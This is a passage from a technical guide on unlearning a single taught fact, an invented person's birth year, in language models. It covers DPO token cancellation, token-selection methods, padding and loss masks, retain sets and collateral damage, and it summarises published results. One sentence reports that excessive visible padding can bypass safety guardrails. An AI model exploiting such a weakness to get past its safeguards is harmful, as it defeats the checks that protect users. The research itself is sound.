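DPO avoids much of this when the two answers share their opening words. The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Let $s$ be the sum for "Ilse Marrow was born in", and let $\ell_{1931}$ and $\ell_{1947}$ be the log-ratios of the two years. The quantity inside the DPO loss is then

$$\beta\left[(s + \ell_{1947}) - (s + \ell_{1931})\right] = \beta\left(\ell_{1947} - \ell_{1931}\right).$$

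The opening's contributions to the loss and gradient cancel exactly, because each of its tokens follows the same text in both answers. (Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can prevent exact cancellation if it differs between the two answers.) Training can still change the opening words, since they depend on the same weights as the year, but the loss doesn't target them directly.

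The signal therefore starts at the first token where the answers differ, which may be partway through the year. Some tokenisers split 1931 into "193" and "1". If the preferred year is 1947, the answers differ from the first piece of the year. If it is 1937, both years start with "193", so the loss compares only the last digits and the model can still place Ilse's birth in the 1930s. A developer who wants to suppress the decade as well needs alternatives from other decades.

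The loss terms for tokens after the year don't cancel, even when the words are identical. If both answers continue "and worked as a bookbinder", those words follow 1947 in one answer and 1931 in the other, so the model computes different probabilities for them. DPO raises the probability of "bookbinder" after 1947 and lowers it after 1931. The two gradients may be similar enough to offset each other at first, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. The easiest remedy is to end both answers at the year, but the developer can also keep the continuation and leave it out of the loss.

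None of this helps when the preferred answer is "I don't know", which doesn't start with the same tokens as the rejected answer, or when the loss uses only the rejected answer. The loss then penalizes every token of the rejected answer unless the developer filters them.

### Ways to choose the tokens

If the fact is a birth year taught in question-answer pairs, a text search can mark the span that states it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) formalises this approach by dividing each answer into unwanted and general words and applying the unlearning objective only to the unwanted ones. A search works less well on synthetic documents because they may imply the birth year without stating it, for example by saying that Ilse turned eighteen in 1949.

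Choosing the tokens by grammar can be automated and takes little computation. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match a target computed in advance from the model's own predictions. At each position, it subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the raw score of the token to be forgotten, then converts the scores back to probabilities to get the target. If 1931 starts with a probability of 0.95, a $\gamma$ of about 7.5 sets its target at 0.01, and the other years keep their relative proportions. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite end point, but the target can still be too low. With $\gamma = 30$, which *UNDIAL* uses in some runs, the target for 1931 would be about two in a trillion.

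A focused variant of UNDIAL applies the loss only to nouns or to named entities, which it finds with the parser spaCy. On passages that a small GPT-Neo model had memorised, both versions balanced forgetting and fluency better than applying the loss to all tokens. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a simplification. On the example sentence, an entity filter would probably select Ilse's name along with the date. A noun filter could do worse by skipping the year, because parsers usually tag years as numbers. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness on TOFU, where both filters select names that merely repeat the question.

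Koh and colleagues instead weight each token by the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over 50 other years, the entropy is 0.39. For a word with a probability of 0.98 and one alternative, it is 0.10. If the other five tokens each have that lower entropy, the year's share of the total weight rises from 17% to 45%. The share grows as the model becomes less sure of the year, but at the start more than half the penalty still falls on the rest of the sentence.

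Comparing two models can also provide token scores. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) trains two assistant models on different parts of the data and selects tokens by the difference between their predictions. A developer who has the checkpoint from before the fact was taught already has a similar pair. Between that checkpoint and the taught model, the log-probability of "1931" might rise by 4.55 and that of "was" by less than 0.1. But the log-probabilities of "bookbinder" and of "Marrow" after "Ilse" also rise sharply, because the comparison finds what the model was taught, including neighbouring knowledge that it should keep.

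In *Forgetting*, Taheri Ghahrizjani, Taban and colleagues (2025) use such a comparison to improve general fine-tuning. They apply gradient ascent to the lowest-scoring 20% to 30% of tokens, whose predictions improved least from initial training. Splitting the tokens at a score of zero made performance worse, so the threshold needs to be tested even when the score is sensible.

Influence functions estimate how much the probability of an output would change if training had given a token slightly more weight. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues used them to find the training tokens that make a model produce toxic text. The plain scores often picked out punctuation and words like "the", so the researchers subtracted each token's influence on harmless text. They also included the tokens immediately before and after each selected one, and capped the selection at 2% of the corpus.

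A developer could subtract a token's influence on Clara's and Anton's birth years from its influence on Ilse Marrow's. This might find indirect statements such as the one about 1949. Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took Coalson and colleagues 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, a 20-million-token synthetic corpus would take about three hours, which is practical. Scoring is unnecessary for a few question-answer pairs in which the year is easy to find.

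The last option is a learned classifier. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) train a linear scorer on the model's hidden states, alternating updates to the scorer and the model. A token scores high if the model can forget it without raising the loss on the retain set. Forgetting "was" makes "Clara Venn was born in 1952" harder to predict, so "was" should score low, while 1931 should score high. The scores depend on the retain set. If it has no other text about Ilse, her name may also score high.

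Yüce and colleagues tested how often each method ranks a fact-bearing token above another token, where guessing gives 50%. Their learned scorer reached 75%, entropy and the noun filter 67% to 68%, and several methods based on auxiliary models or probability masks 54% to 63%. Koh and colleagues, using labels from another source, had found that entropy beat every other method by at least 6 points. The ranking of the simpler methods therefore seems to depend partly on who marked the correct spans. The learned scorer also helped less on the smallest forget sets, so it is a doubtful choice for a single claim.

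### Whether filtering helps

Yüce and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from that of the loss. They suppressed 20 of TOFU's 200 authors in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Their score is the percentage drop in a language-model judge's rating of answers about the forgotten authors, minus the percentage drop for the retained authors. They used both plain gradient ascent and a saturated loss, $p^{\beta}\log p$, which stops lowering a token's probability once it reaches $e^{-1/\beta}$.

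| Tokens that carry the forget loss | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | not reported | 41.5 |
| Tokens in the reference labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Correct labels helped little on their own, as did a saturated loss, which stops pushing at a set point. Using both more than doubled the score. The saturated loss also suits a developer who has the pre-teaching checkpoint, since setting $\beta$ to about 0.22 puts the stopping point at 0.01. In a separate test on real public figures from RWKU, the learned token weights raised NPO's score from 8.5 to 18.9. Each of these results comes from a single run.

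Koh and colleagues' results also support filtering, though less consistently. With the same number of authors and model size, entropy weighting raised forget quality from 0.002 under plain gradient ascent to about 0.32, which clearly passes the test. The average probability of the informative tokens fell from 0.957 to 0.415, within about 0.2% of the figure for a model trained without the forgotten authors. Restricting the loss to named entities was worse than using no filter, lowering forget quality to about $10^{-8}$. On a larger model, Llama 2 7B, entropy weighting failed the test with 0.01, while ordinary NPO passed with 0.47.

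The focused version of UNDIAL also did poorly in Yüce and colleagues' comparison. It nearly matched their method on overlap with the original wording, but it scored 35.4 with the judge, while their method scored 78.1. The gap suggests that this version of UNDIAL suppressed the original wording more than the facts.

In the test most like the Ilse Marrow case, Deeb and Roger placed the loss only on the year in statements such as "The WHO was founded in 1949". For both gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, the results did not differ significantly from those with loss on every token. This is probably because the retain loss already protected ordinary grammar. Their main measure, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, also would not detect slightly worse prose.

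Another of their experiments, on questions about dangerous knowledge, is weak evidence that filtering itself helped. Gradient difference worked best when suppression, retraining and evaluation all used multiple-choice questions and only the answer tokens carried the loss. But the matching formats may account for much of that success, because the model was trained on the same kind of answer that the test scored.

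When the fact to suppress is one known birth year, a token filter adds little to a matched DPO pair that ends at the year, because the shared opening already cancels out of the comparison. With gradient ascent or NPO, marking the year by hand takes almost no effort and keeps the loss off the name. The developer still needs a loss whose updates shrink as training proceeds, or a rule for when to stop.

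### Masking a token without deleting it

The model still sees a token that is left out of the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, where they fine-tuned a small OLMo model on TOFU answers with zero loss on the authors' names. The names stayed in the text, so the model could use them when learning to predict the words that followed.

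The trained model gave an author's name in 4.1% of its outputs, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training on the same answers. It often used "he" or "she" instead. It still answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% for the original model, so it had learned facts about people whose names it rarely produced. Replacing the zero loss with unlikelihood training reduced the share of outputs containing a name to 1.5%, with similar accuracy.

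The choice of which tokens carry the loss matters for the retain set. Suppose a developer wants to preserve Ilse's occupation and keeps the sentence "Born in 1931, Ilse Marrow became a bookbinder and turned eighteen in 1949." If the loss skips 1931 but includes 1949, the model learns to predict 1949 with 1931 still in its context, which strengthens the link between the two dates. Skipping 1931 also doesn't lower its probability, because a token with zero loss provides no training signal to change it.

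Deleting the date avoids this but can leave broken text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared two ways to filter medical content from pretraining data. They either masked the loss on medical tokens, leaving them visible to the model, or replaced each one with a placeholder. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical ability took roughly four times as much retraining on medical text after replacement as after masking. These models had never learned the material properly, so the ratio may not hold for a fact already in the weights. Even so, the result favours rewriting retained sentences without the date over masking it.

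### Two masks for padding

Training code processes several texts together as a batch, and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens until all rows have the same length. Two masks tell the program how to treat each position. The attention mask determines which tokens the model can use as context, and the loss mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. Suppose the forget loss is gradient ascent on the year alone, while the retain loss covers whole answers such as "Clara Venn was born in 1952". The correct masks are then:

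| Part of the row | Attention mask | Loss mask, answer to suppress | Loss mask, answer to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name and "was born in" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real end-of-text token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attention mask and the loss mask are set separately. Padding tokens can still add to the loss if only the attention mask is set, and the model may still process them as text if only the loss mask is set.

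The padding side determines which mistake does more harm. In most language models, each token can use only the tokens before it, so padding on the right cannot affect the real text, even if the attention mask is wrong. The main concern is then the loss mask. With padding on the left, an incorrect attention mask lets every real token use the padding as context. The code must also number positions from the first real token, or the text may appear to begin partway through a document.

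Right padding is therefore convenient for training, but generation normally needs left padding. The model continues from the end of each row, so with right padding it would continue from filler instead of the question. A developer who trains the model correctly can still get a misleading result by testing it with right padding.

*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) tested models with padding deliberately left visible to them. Even small amounts shifted the models' activations and lowered the quality of text from smaller and older models, while excessive padding could bypass safety guardrails. An evaluation that fails to mask padding might count Ilse's birth year as suppressed when the padding has only disrupted how the model processes the question.

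### Answers of unequal length

DPO normally adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer has more terms that can change the total. Suppose the preferred answer has 24 tokens and each gains 0.1 in log-probability. Its total rises by 2.4 and the DPO loss falls, although the probability of 1931 may not have changed. Padding makes this worse if the loss includes it, because it adds meaningless terms to the shorter answer's total.

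Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of length but creates two other problems. First, a long answer dilutes the one change that matters. If the log-ratio of the token 1931 falls by 4.6, the average falls by 0.77 for a 6-token answer but by only 0.19 for a 24-token answer.

Averaging also breaks the cancellation of the shared opening. Suppose the rejected answer has 6 tokens, the preferred one has 24, and both begin "Ilse Marrow was born in". The opening's summed log-ratio $s$ then contributes

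$$\frac{s}{24} - \frac{s}{6} = -\frac{s}{8}$$

to the difference that DPO tries to increase. Training can increase it by making $s$ smaller, which lowers the probability of Ilse's name and the ordinary grammar around it. If the preferred answer is the shorter one, training pushes the opening up instead. Pairs with the same number of tokens avoid the problem altogether. Summing and averaging then differ only by a constant factor, which the developer can absorb into $\beta$ and the learning rate.

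The average must also divide by the number of tokens that carry the loss. If only one token in a row of 64 positions carries the loss, dividing by 64 makes its gradient 64 times smaller. Because padding extends each row to the length of the longest text in the batch, the same example may then get a larger gradient in one batch than in another.

Padding also needs to be excluded when a method summarises a sentence by averaging the model's activations over all positions. If a 7-token sentence sits in a row of 64, padding makes up 89% of the positions in an unmasked average, so two short sentences can look almost identical regardless of their content. A developer who follows Razin and colleagues in removing pairs with very similar internal representations might therefore discard most of the short pairs. Using the activation at the last position causes a similar problem under right padding, because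 that position holds a padding token.

### When padding and stopping share a token

A language model ends a text by producing an end-of-text token. Some models have no separate padding token, so developers reuse this one as padding. The same token can then mark either the end of a text or padding that should be ignored.

Suppose a row of ten tokens contains a six-token rejected answer, the real end-of-text token, and three copies of that token as padding. If gradient ascent covers the whole row, four of the ten loss terms lower the probability of stopping, and only one lowers the probability of 1931. If the same answer is padded to 64 tokens, 58 terms lower the probability of stopping, and still only one lowers the probability of 1931. The model may learn to keep generating after its answers while largely retaining the date.

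Excluding padding from the loss can also exclude the real end of an answer if the same token is used for padding and end-of-text. PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss skips any position with a target of −100, and batching code often assigns that value to every token that matches the padding token. This is harmless on the rejected answer, where the developer doesn't want to penalise stopping, but on retained and preferred answers it means the model isn't trained on when to stop. An already trained model won't forget how to stop immediately, but the loss won't correct any drift in this behaviour as the weights change.

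The solution is to mask padding by position, using each text's original length, or to pad with a token that never appears in real text. The loss should include the real end token of each retained answer. The developer should also check which token ends a reply, because many chat models use an end-of-turn token that differs from the end-of-text token.

Run-on text can also have causes other than faulty padding. After SDF, between 2% and 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, began normally but trailed off into random tokens or text resembling a web document. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had almost no such outputs. Synthetic documents lack chat formatting, so training on them plausibly makes a model less likely to end its replies properly. But adding stop tokens to the documents did not solve the problem, perhaps because ending a document and ending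 a chat reply are partly separate skills.

Before suppressing anything, the developer should therefore measure how often the taught model fails to stop. Run-on text can also distort the suppression test, because 1931 is more likely to appear in a longer output.

### Checking one batch before training

Most of these errors produce no warning, and the loss may fall normally while they do their damage. A developer can find many of them by examining a single batch that contains both short and long answers:

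1. Print every token beside its attention mask, loss mask and weight. Check that the penalty falls on the prediction of 1931 and not on the token before or after it.
2. Find the real ending of each answer. It should count in retained answers, carry no penalty in rejected ones, and remain distinct from the filler.
3. Compute each answer's log-probability alone and then inside the padded batch. Apart from small rounding differences, the two values should match.
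4. With dropout off, compare the model with its frozen reference before the first update. Every log-ratio should be zero. In the scaling used for DPO and NPO above, the loss should equal $(2/\beta)\log 2$, or about 13.9 when $\beta = 0.1$.
5. For a matched DPO pair, calculate the gradient with and without the shared opening in the loss. The results should agree if the answers have equal length.
6. Generate replies to several left-padded questions of different lengths, and check that the model answers the right question and stops.

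## Keeping neighbouring knowledge and measuring the damage

Even when training applies the right loss to the right tokens, suppressing 1931 can damage other facts. A retain set mostly protects facts that resemble its examples, so a developer has to work out in advance which facts are at risk.

### Kinds of neighbouring knowledge

One way to define closeness is with a knowledge graph, a network in which people and things are nodes and relations are links. *GONE* (2026) counts facts within three links of the target's subject as neighbours. Ilse Marrow's occupation is one link away from her, and her brother Anton's birth year is two links away.

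A graph doesn't capture neighbours that are similar only in wording. Clara Venn has no link to Ilse, but "When was Clara Venn born?" is worded almost the same as the question the model is learning not to answer. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work that found the most damage on questions with the same sentence structure. The paper also counts facts about the answer as neighbours. If the target claim is that Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, facts about Florence are at risk. For Ilse, these would be other facts about 1931.

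| Shared with the target claim | Example to keep | Retain examples that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ilse was a bookbinder | Other facts about Ilse, in several wordings |
| Family or topic | Anton was born in 1934 | Facts about her relatives and her trade |
| Relation and question format | Clara was born in 1952 | Birth years of many unconnected people, asked in the same words |
| Answer | The Empire State Building opened in 1931 | Facts whose correct answer is 1931 |
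| Word | Bone marrow makes blood cells | Sentences that use "marrow" in another sense |
| Document | Everything else in Ilse's biography | The same passage, rewritten without the date |
| Nothing | Lima is the capital of Peru | General questions and ordinary web text |

The retain examples must not imply the claim. "Anton was born in 1934" is harmless alone, but together with "Anton is three years younger than Ilse" it gives Ilse's birth year. The developer has to drop one of the two or accept that the model may still be able to work out the year by subtraction.

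In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the retain set leaves out some of these kinds. They suppressed 25 facts about the Challenger disaster in Llama 3.2 3B, using a retain set that covered only related topics, and then asked separate questions of each kind. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the target.

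| Questions answered correctly | Original model | Gradient difference | NPO | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | 44.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Closely related topics | 36.0% | 13.6% | 20.8% | 32.0% |
| More distant topics | 47.6% | 18.8% | 38.0% | 43.2% |
| Same question format, unrelated subject | 36.0% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% |
| Shared word, such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep | 70.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 70.0% |
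| General knowledge | 86.0% | 64.0% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

A developer who checked only general knowledge would conclude that NPO had done almost no harm. Some failures were unrelated to space. Every suppressed model except the JensUn++ one gave a wrong or garbled answer when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget texts in a random direction, reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case.

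Peleg and colleagues then added three kinds of questions to the retain set: questions about the shuttle itself, questions in the same format and questions with shared words. Average accuracy on retained knowledge was 51.1% in the original model. With the added questions, it rose from 23.8% to 45.2% for gradient difference and from 47.1% to 50.5% for JensUn++. It stayed at about 40% for NPO, but the share of target facts that could still be recovered with at least one question fell from 96% to 12%. The added retain questions may not explain all of these changes, because the researchers also added reversed questions to the forget set. The knowledge closest to the target remained the hardest to protect. When the researchers used the expanded data to suppress four topics in turn, accuracy on the closest questions fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with gradient difference.

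### Two ways to hold a neighbour in place

The simpler protection is the ordinary next-token loss on retain examples, as in gradient difference. The alternative is a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the taught model. Let $p_0(v)$ be the probability that the frozen copy gives to token $v$ at some position in a retain text, and $p(v)$ the probability from the model in training. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

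$$D = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Some methods swap the roles of the two models or use a symmetric variant.

Suppose the taught model gives Clara's birth year, 1952, a probability of 0.95. The ordinary loss pushes the score of 1952 up with strength $1-p$, which is 0.05 at the start. It keeps pushing until the probability reaches 1, making the model more certain than it was. The penalty pushes with strength $p_0-p$, where $p_0$ is the original probability, so its strength is zero at the start. If suppression lowers the probability to 0.5, the two strengths are 0.50 and 0.45, so both resist the damage about equally. The penalty also requires no correct answers, so a developer can apply it to any text. It preserves the model's uncertainty and errors along with its knowledge.

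The ordinary retain loss can hide damage because it teaches the model the retain examples themselves. In Peleg and colleagues' first experiment, the original model correctly answered 27.7% of the retain questions used in training. After NPO with an ordinary retain loss, it correctly answered 76.5% of them, but its accuracy on new questions about closely related topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. Three methods that keep the model close to its original behaviour scored 24% to 27% on the training questions and 32% to 38% on the new ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods also differ in how they suppress the target, and one of them, RMU, hardly suppressed it at all. It is still a good reason to test neighbouring knowledge with questions that were not used in training.

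When a penalty starts at zero, the forget loss dominates the early steps. JensUn++ compensates by scaling the forget loss at each step so that its gradient at the model's output scores is about as large as that of the retain loss. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same type, such as two paraphrases or two fill-in-the-blank sentences, so that the model can't tell them apart by their format. The pairing helped every method the researchers tried it on.

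### Why the damage spreads

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes a small experiment in which training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" also suppressed "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is", about 75% as strongly. The effect was generally somewhat stronger for countries closer to France. It applied only to correct answers, so the model became no less likely to call Paris the capital of Italy, and it barely carried over to languages with other alphabets. The researchers guess that the model was mostly losing the meaning of the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence.

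Gradients explain how this can happen. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the target's log-probability and $g_n$ that of a neighbour's. A small step against $g_f$ lowers the target's log-probability in proportion to $g_f \cdot g_f$ and the neighbour's in proportion to $g_f \cdot g_n$. The neighbour therefore loses this fraction of what the target loses:

$$\frac{g_f \cdot g_n}{g_f \cdot g_f}$$

If a model has five weights, of which three help with both capitals, one only with France's and one only with Italy's, then $g_f = (1,1,1,1,0)$ and $g_n = (1,1,1,0,1)$, and the fraction is 3/4. The forget loss doesn't favour the weight specific to France. Birth years are probably similar, since a model can make 1931 less likely after "Ilse Marrow was born in" by becoming worse at birth years in general.

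Training on a retain set repairs this damage only after it has happened, and only where the retain examples reveal it. The report proposes Disruption Masking, which tries to prevent the damage. It changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient for that weight have the same sign, which means the change should also help on the retain examples. In the five-weight model, it would block changes to the three shared weights.

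An older technique, A-GEM, removes only the part of the update that conflicts with the retain gradient overall. In the same example, it would still lower each shared weight by a quarter of the original step and raise the Italy-only weight by three quarters of that step to compensate. The model would still recall Italy's capital, but it would get worse at recalling any other capital that depends on the shared weights. In the researchers' experiments, A-GEM helped, but Disruption Masking worked better. Disruption Masking is less reliable for weights that hardly affect the retain examples. Their retain gradients are near zero and have close to random signs, so the mask may block a useful change or allow a harmful one.

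A commenter objected that the comparison method had damaged the model far more than a well-tuned run should. The researchers replied that slower training would have let the retain loss prevent more of the damage, though not all of it, but would have taken much longer. Masking's advantage may therefore be partly that it is faster.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured the spread on a larger scale. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and suppressed each set in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forgotten passages, by 3.8 on other passages in the same area, and by 2.4 on passages in unrelated areas. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by at most 65%, even on the forgotten passages.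 In every setting, average damage fell with distance from the forgotten passages.

Gradient ascent without a retain term lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. On this test, it harmed distant knowledge (2.9 points) nearly as much as related knowledge (3.6 points).

Su and colleagues also define a collateral damage ratio, which divides the change in log-perplexity on the text to be kept by the change on the forgotten text. The ratio is 0 if suppression affects only the forgotten text and 1 if it affects both equally. The averages above give about 0.8 for text from the same area and 0.5 for text from unrelated areas. The researchers could predict much of the variation in this ratio before any suppression, mainly from how similar the two sets of text were. A developer could use such a prediction to decide which neighbouring knowledge most needs retain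 examples.

### How the teaching affects later suppression

Similarity between facts isn't the only cause of spillover. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts the same and changed only the text that taught them. Their first dataset holds 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". The second extends TOFU's set of invented authors. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B under several teaching regimes:

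- In the single regime, one text states each fact.
- In the paraphrased regimes, three differently worded texts state each target fact, each neighbouring fact, or every fact.
- In the chunked regime, each training text is a passage that combines all the facts about one person, in three versions.
- An isolated version of the chunked regime gives each fact its own sentence within the passage.

They then suppressed 100 randomly chosen facts about the invented people, or 40 question-answer pairs about the authors. In a variant of the chunked regime, they instead suppressed everything about ten people or two authors. They used three suppression methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target facts, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. The suppression texts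 used wordings that had not appeared in the teaching.

To score a run, Wu and colleagues measured the average probability of correct completions for both the target facts and the neighbours as suppression grew stronger. They divided each by its starting value, plotted neighbours against targets and took the area under the curve. If targets and neighbours vanish at equal rates, the curve is a diagonal line and the score is 0.5. If the neighbours stay intact until the targets are gone, the score is 1. These are the scores when the suppression data held one text per fact:

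| Teaching text | Gradient ascent, Llama | Gradient ascent, Gemma | Task vector, Llama | Gradient difference, Llama | Gradient difference, Llama, TOFU authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Only targets paraphrased | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Only neighbours paraphrased | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Everything paraphrased | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
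| Mixed passages | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed passages, whole person suppressed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 | not reported |

Paraphrasing only the targets made them harder to suppress without harming their neighbours. Paraphrasing the neighbours or everything generally helped, though the gains on Llama were often tiny. Repetition may explain part of this, because a fact with three wordings appeared three times as often in training. The experiments did not separate the effects of repetition and varied wording.

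How the passages presented the facts made the largest difference. When a passage mixed the target with its neighbours, most scores fell to about 0.5, meaning that suppression removed both at nearly the same rate. Gradient difference, which trains on the neighbours directly, scored only 0.56 on the invented people and 0.47 on TOFU's authors. The one clear exception was gradient ascent on TOFU's authors in Llama, which scored 0.58, barely below the 0.59 for single texts. Giving each fact its own sentence recovered most of the loss on Llama and Gemma, but less on Qwen. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model taught from mixed passages ties all of a person's facts to the representation of the name, so an update aimed at one fact also affects the others.

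Even the methods that score better do a lot of damage to neighbouring facts. With one text per fact, Llama's average probability on reworded facts was about 0.47 before suppression. When gradient ascent had brought the targets down to 0.10, the neighbours had fallen to 0.16. Paraphrasing the neighbours raised their probability to 0.21, and the best combination in the study, task vectors with three suppression texts per fact, reached 0.30.

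Varied training text helps a model use a fact, but if only the fact to be suppressed is taught this way, suppressing it does more damage to its neighbours. Synthetic documents add a further risk, since a generated biography of Ilse Marrow will naturally mention her birth, trade and brother in the same paragraph. A developer who expects to suppress the date should teach it in separate documents, or at least in separate sentences, and give the neighbours as many wordings as the date. The study did not test whether extra paraphrases of the neighbours still help if the model sees them only after the original teaching.

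### Choosing the forget set

The forget set can also damage neighbouring knowledge, especially when a developer doesn't know exactly which texts taught the unwanted statement. A search for "Ilse Marrow" in a synthetic corpus would return many passages that are mostly about bookbinding, and suppressing whole passages would also suppress knowledge of bookbinding.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books that models may reproduce word for word. The source text is hard to isolate. For example, the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. For each of six models, the researchers chose 50 works to suppress and built forget sets in different ways. They then counted how many passages the model could still reproduce,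 both from those works and from works it was supposed to keep.

SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, worked badly with forget sets built by keyword search over a pretraining corpus. On average, the number of reproducible passages fell by 21.4% for the works meant to be forgotten and by 23.4% for the other works. On Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was much larger for the other works (51.2%) than for those meant to be forgotten (28.9%).

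The researchers then used the exact passages from the test as the forget set, which no real developer could do. This raised suppression of the requested works to 99.4%, but the model also lost 86.3% of the reproducible passages from the other works, and its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 5.5 points. With UNDIAL, on three of the models, using the same passages did about as much harm to the other works but barely changed the general benchmark scores. A precise forget set is therefore not enough on its own. These figures come from copying long texts, where a model might lose the general habit of reciting lyrics. A single birth year may be much easier to isolate. The developer of the Ilse Marrow model also has the teaching data, and can build a forget set from only the sentences that state or imply the date.

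### Harmless questions that mention the target

A suppressed model may answer a question correctly when it is asked alone but fail when the prompt also mentions the suppressed subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RA²*, using models trained to forget hazardous biology. Asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered chlorophyll. When the researchers put a harmless preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, the model produced "This is a saaaa". RMU-LAT, a version with adversarial training, also answered the plain question but produced gibberish after the preface.

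To measure this, the researchers placed a question about hazardous knowledge before each question from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and graded only the MMLU answer. The RMU version of Zephyr 7B scored 56.5% on plain MMLU questions, close to the original model's 58.1%. With the hazardous question in front, it scored 29.5%, compared with 55.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

Ling and colleagues blame the direction in which such methods move the activations. RMU pushes the activations for forget texts away from their usual values without controlling where they end up. If the new values are unlike any the later layers received in training, any prompt that triggers the same activations can break the model. Their remedy, RA², stores 5,000 representative activations from retain texts and pulls each forget-text activation towards the nearest few. A second term penalises changes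 to the activations of retain texts in a later layer.

With RA², plain MMLU accuracy was 56.6%, and accuracy after a hazardous question was 42.2%. RA² suppressed the hazardous knowledge about as much as RMU did (29.8% and 28.6% accuracy on the biology questions, down from 63.7%). The model also still gave the chlorophyll answer after the preface. Reversing the direction of the pull left suppression and plain MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but cut accuracy after a hazardous question to 24.0%, which supports the explanation. Without the retain penalty, plain MMLU accuracy fell to 26.8%.

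RA² still leaves a gap of almost 14 points from the original model, and 22 points on Qwen3 8B. Ling and colleagues tested it on broad hazardous subjects and book passages, not on a single taught fact, so we don't know how well it would work for a birth year. A developer can easily reuse the test by writing "I was reading about Ilse Marrow" before a set of unrelated questions and checking whether the answers change.

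### Using the fact when the prompt supplies it

A user may paste Ilse's biography into the prompt and ask when she was born. The model then only needs to read the date from the prompt, and the developer usually wants it to. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability contextual utility and finds that suppression often destroys it.

The researchers suppressed knowledge of 5% of TOFU's authors in Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B with six methods, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. After NPO, the Gemma model answered that one author grew up in Tokyo, although its prompt included the fact that she grew up in Karachi. A language-model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated the test after adding a KL penalty to three of the methods. On prompts that contain the answer, this penalty keeps the model's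 predictions close to those it made before suppression.

| Model and method | Answer in prompt | Answer in prompt, with penalty | No answer in prompt | No answer in prompt, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
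| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

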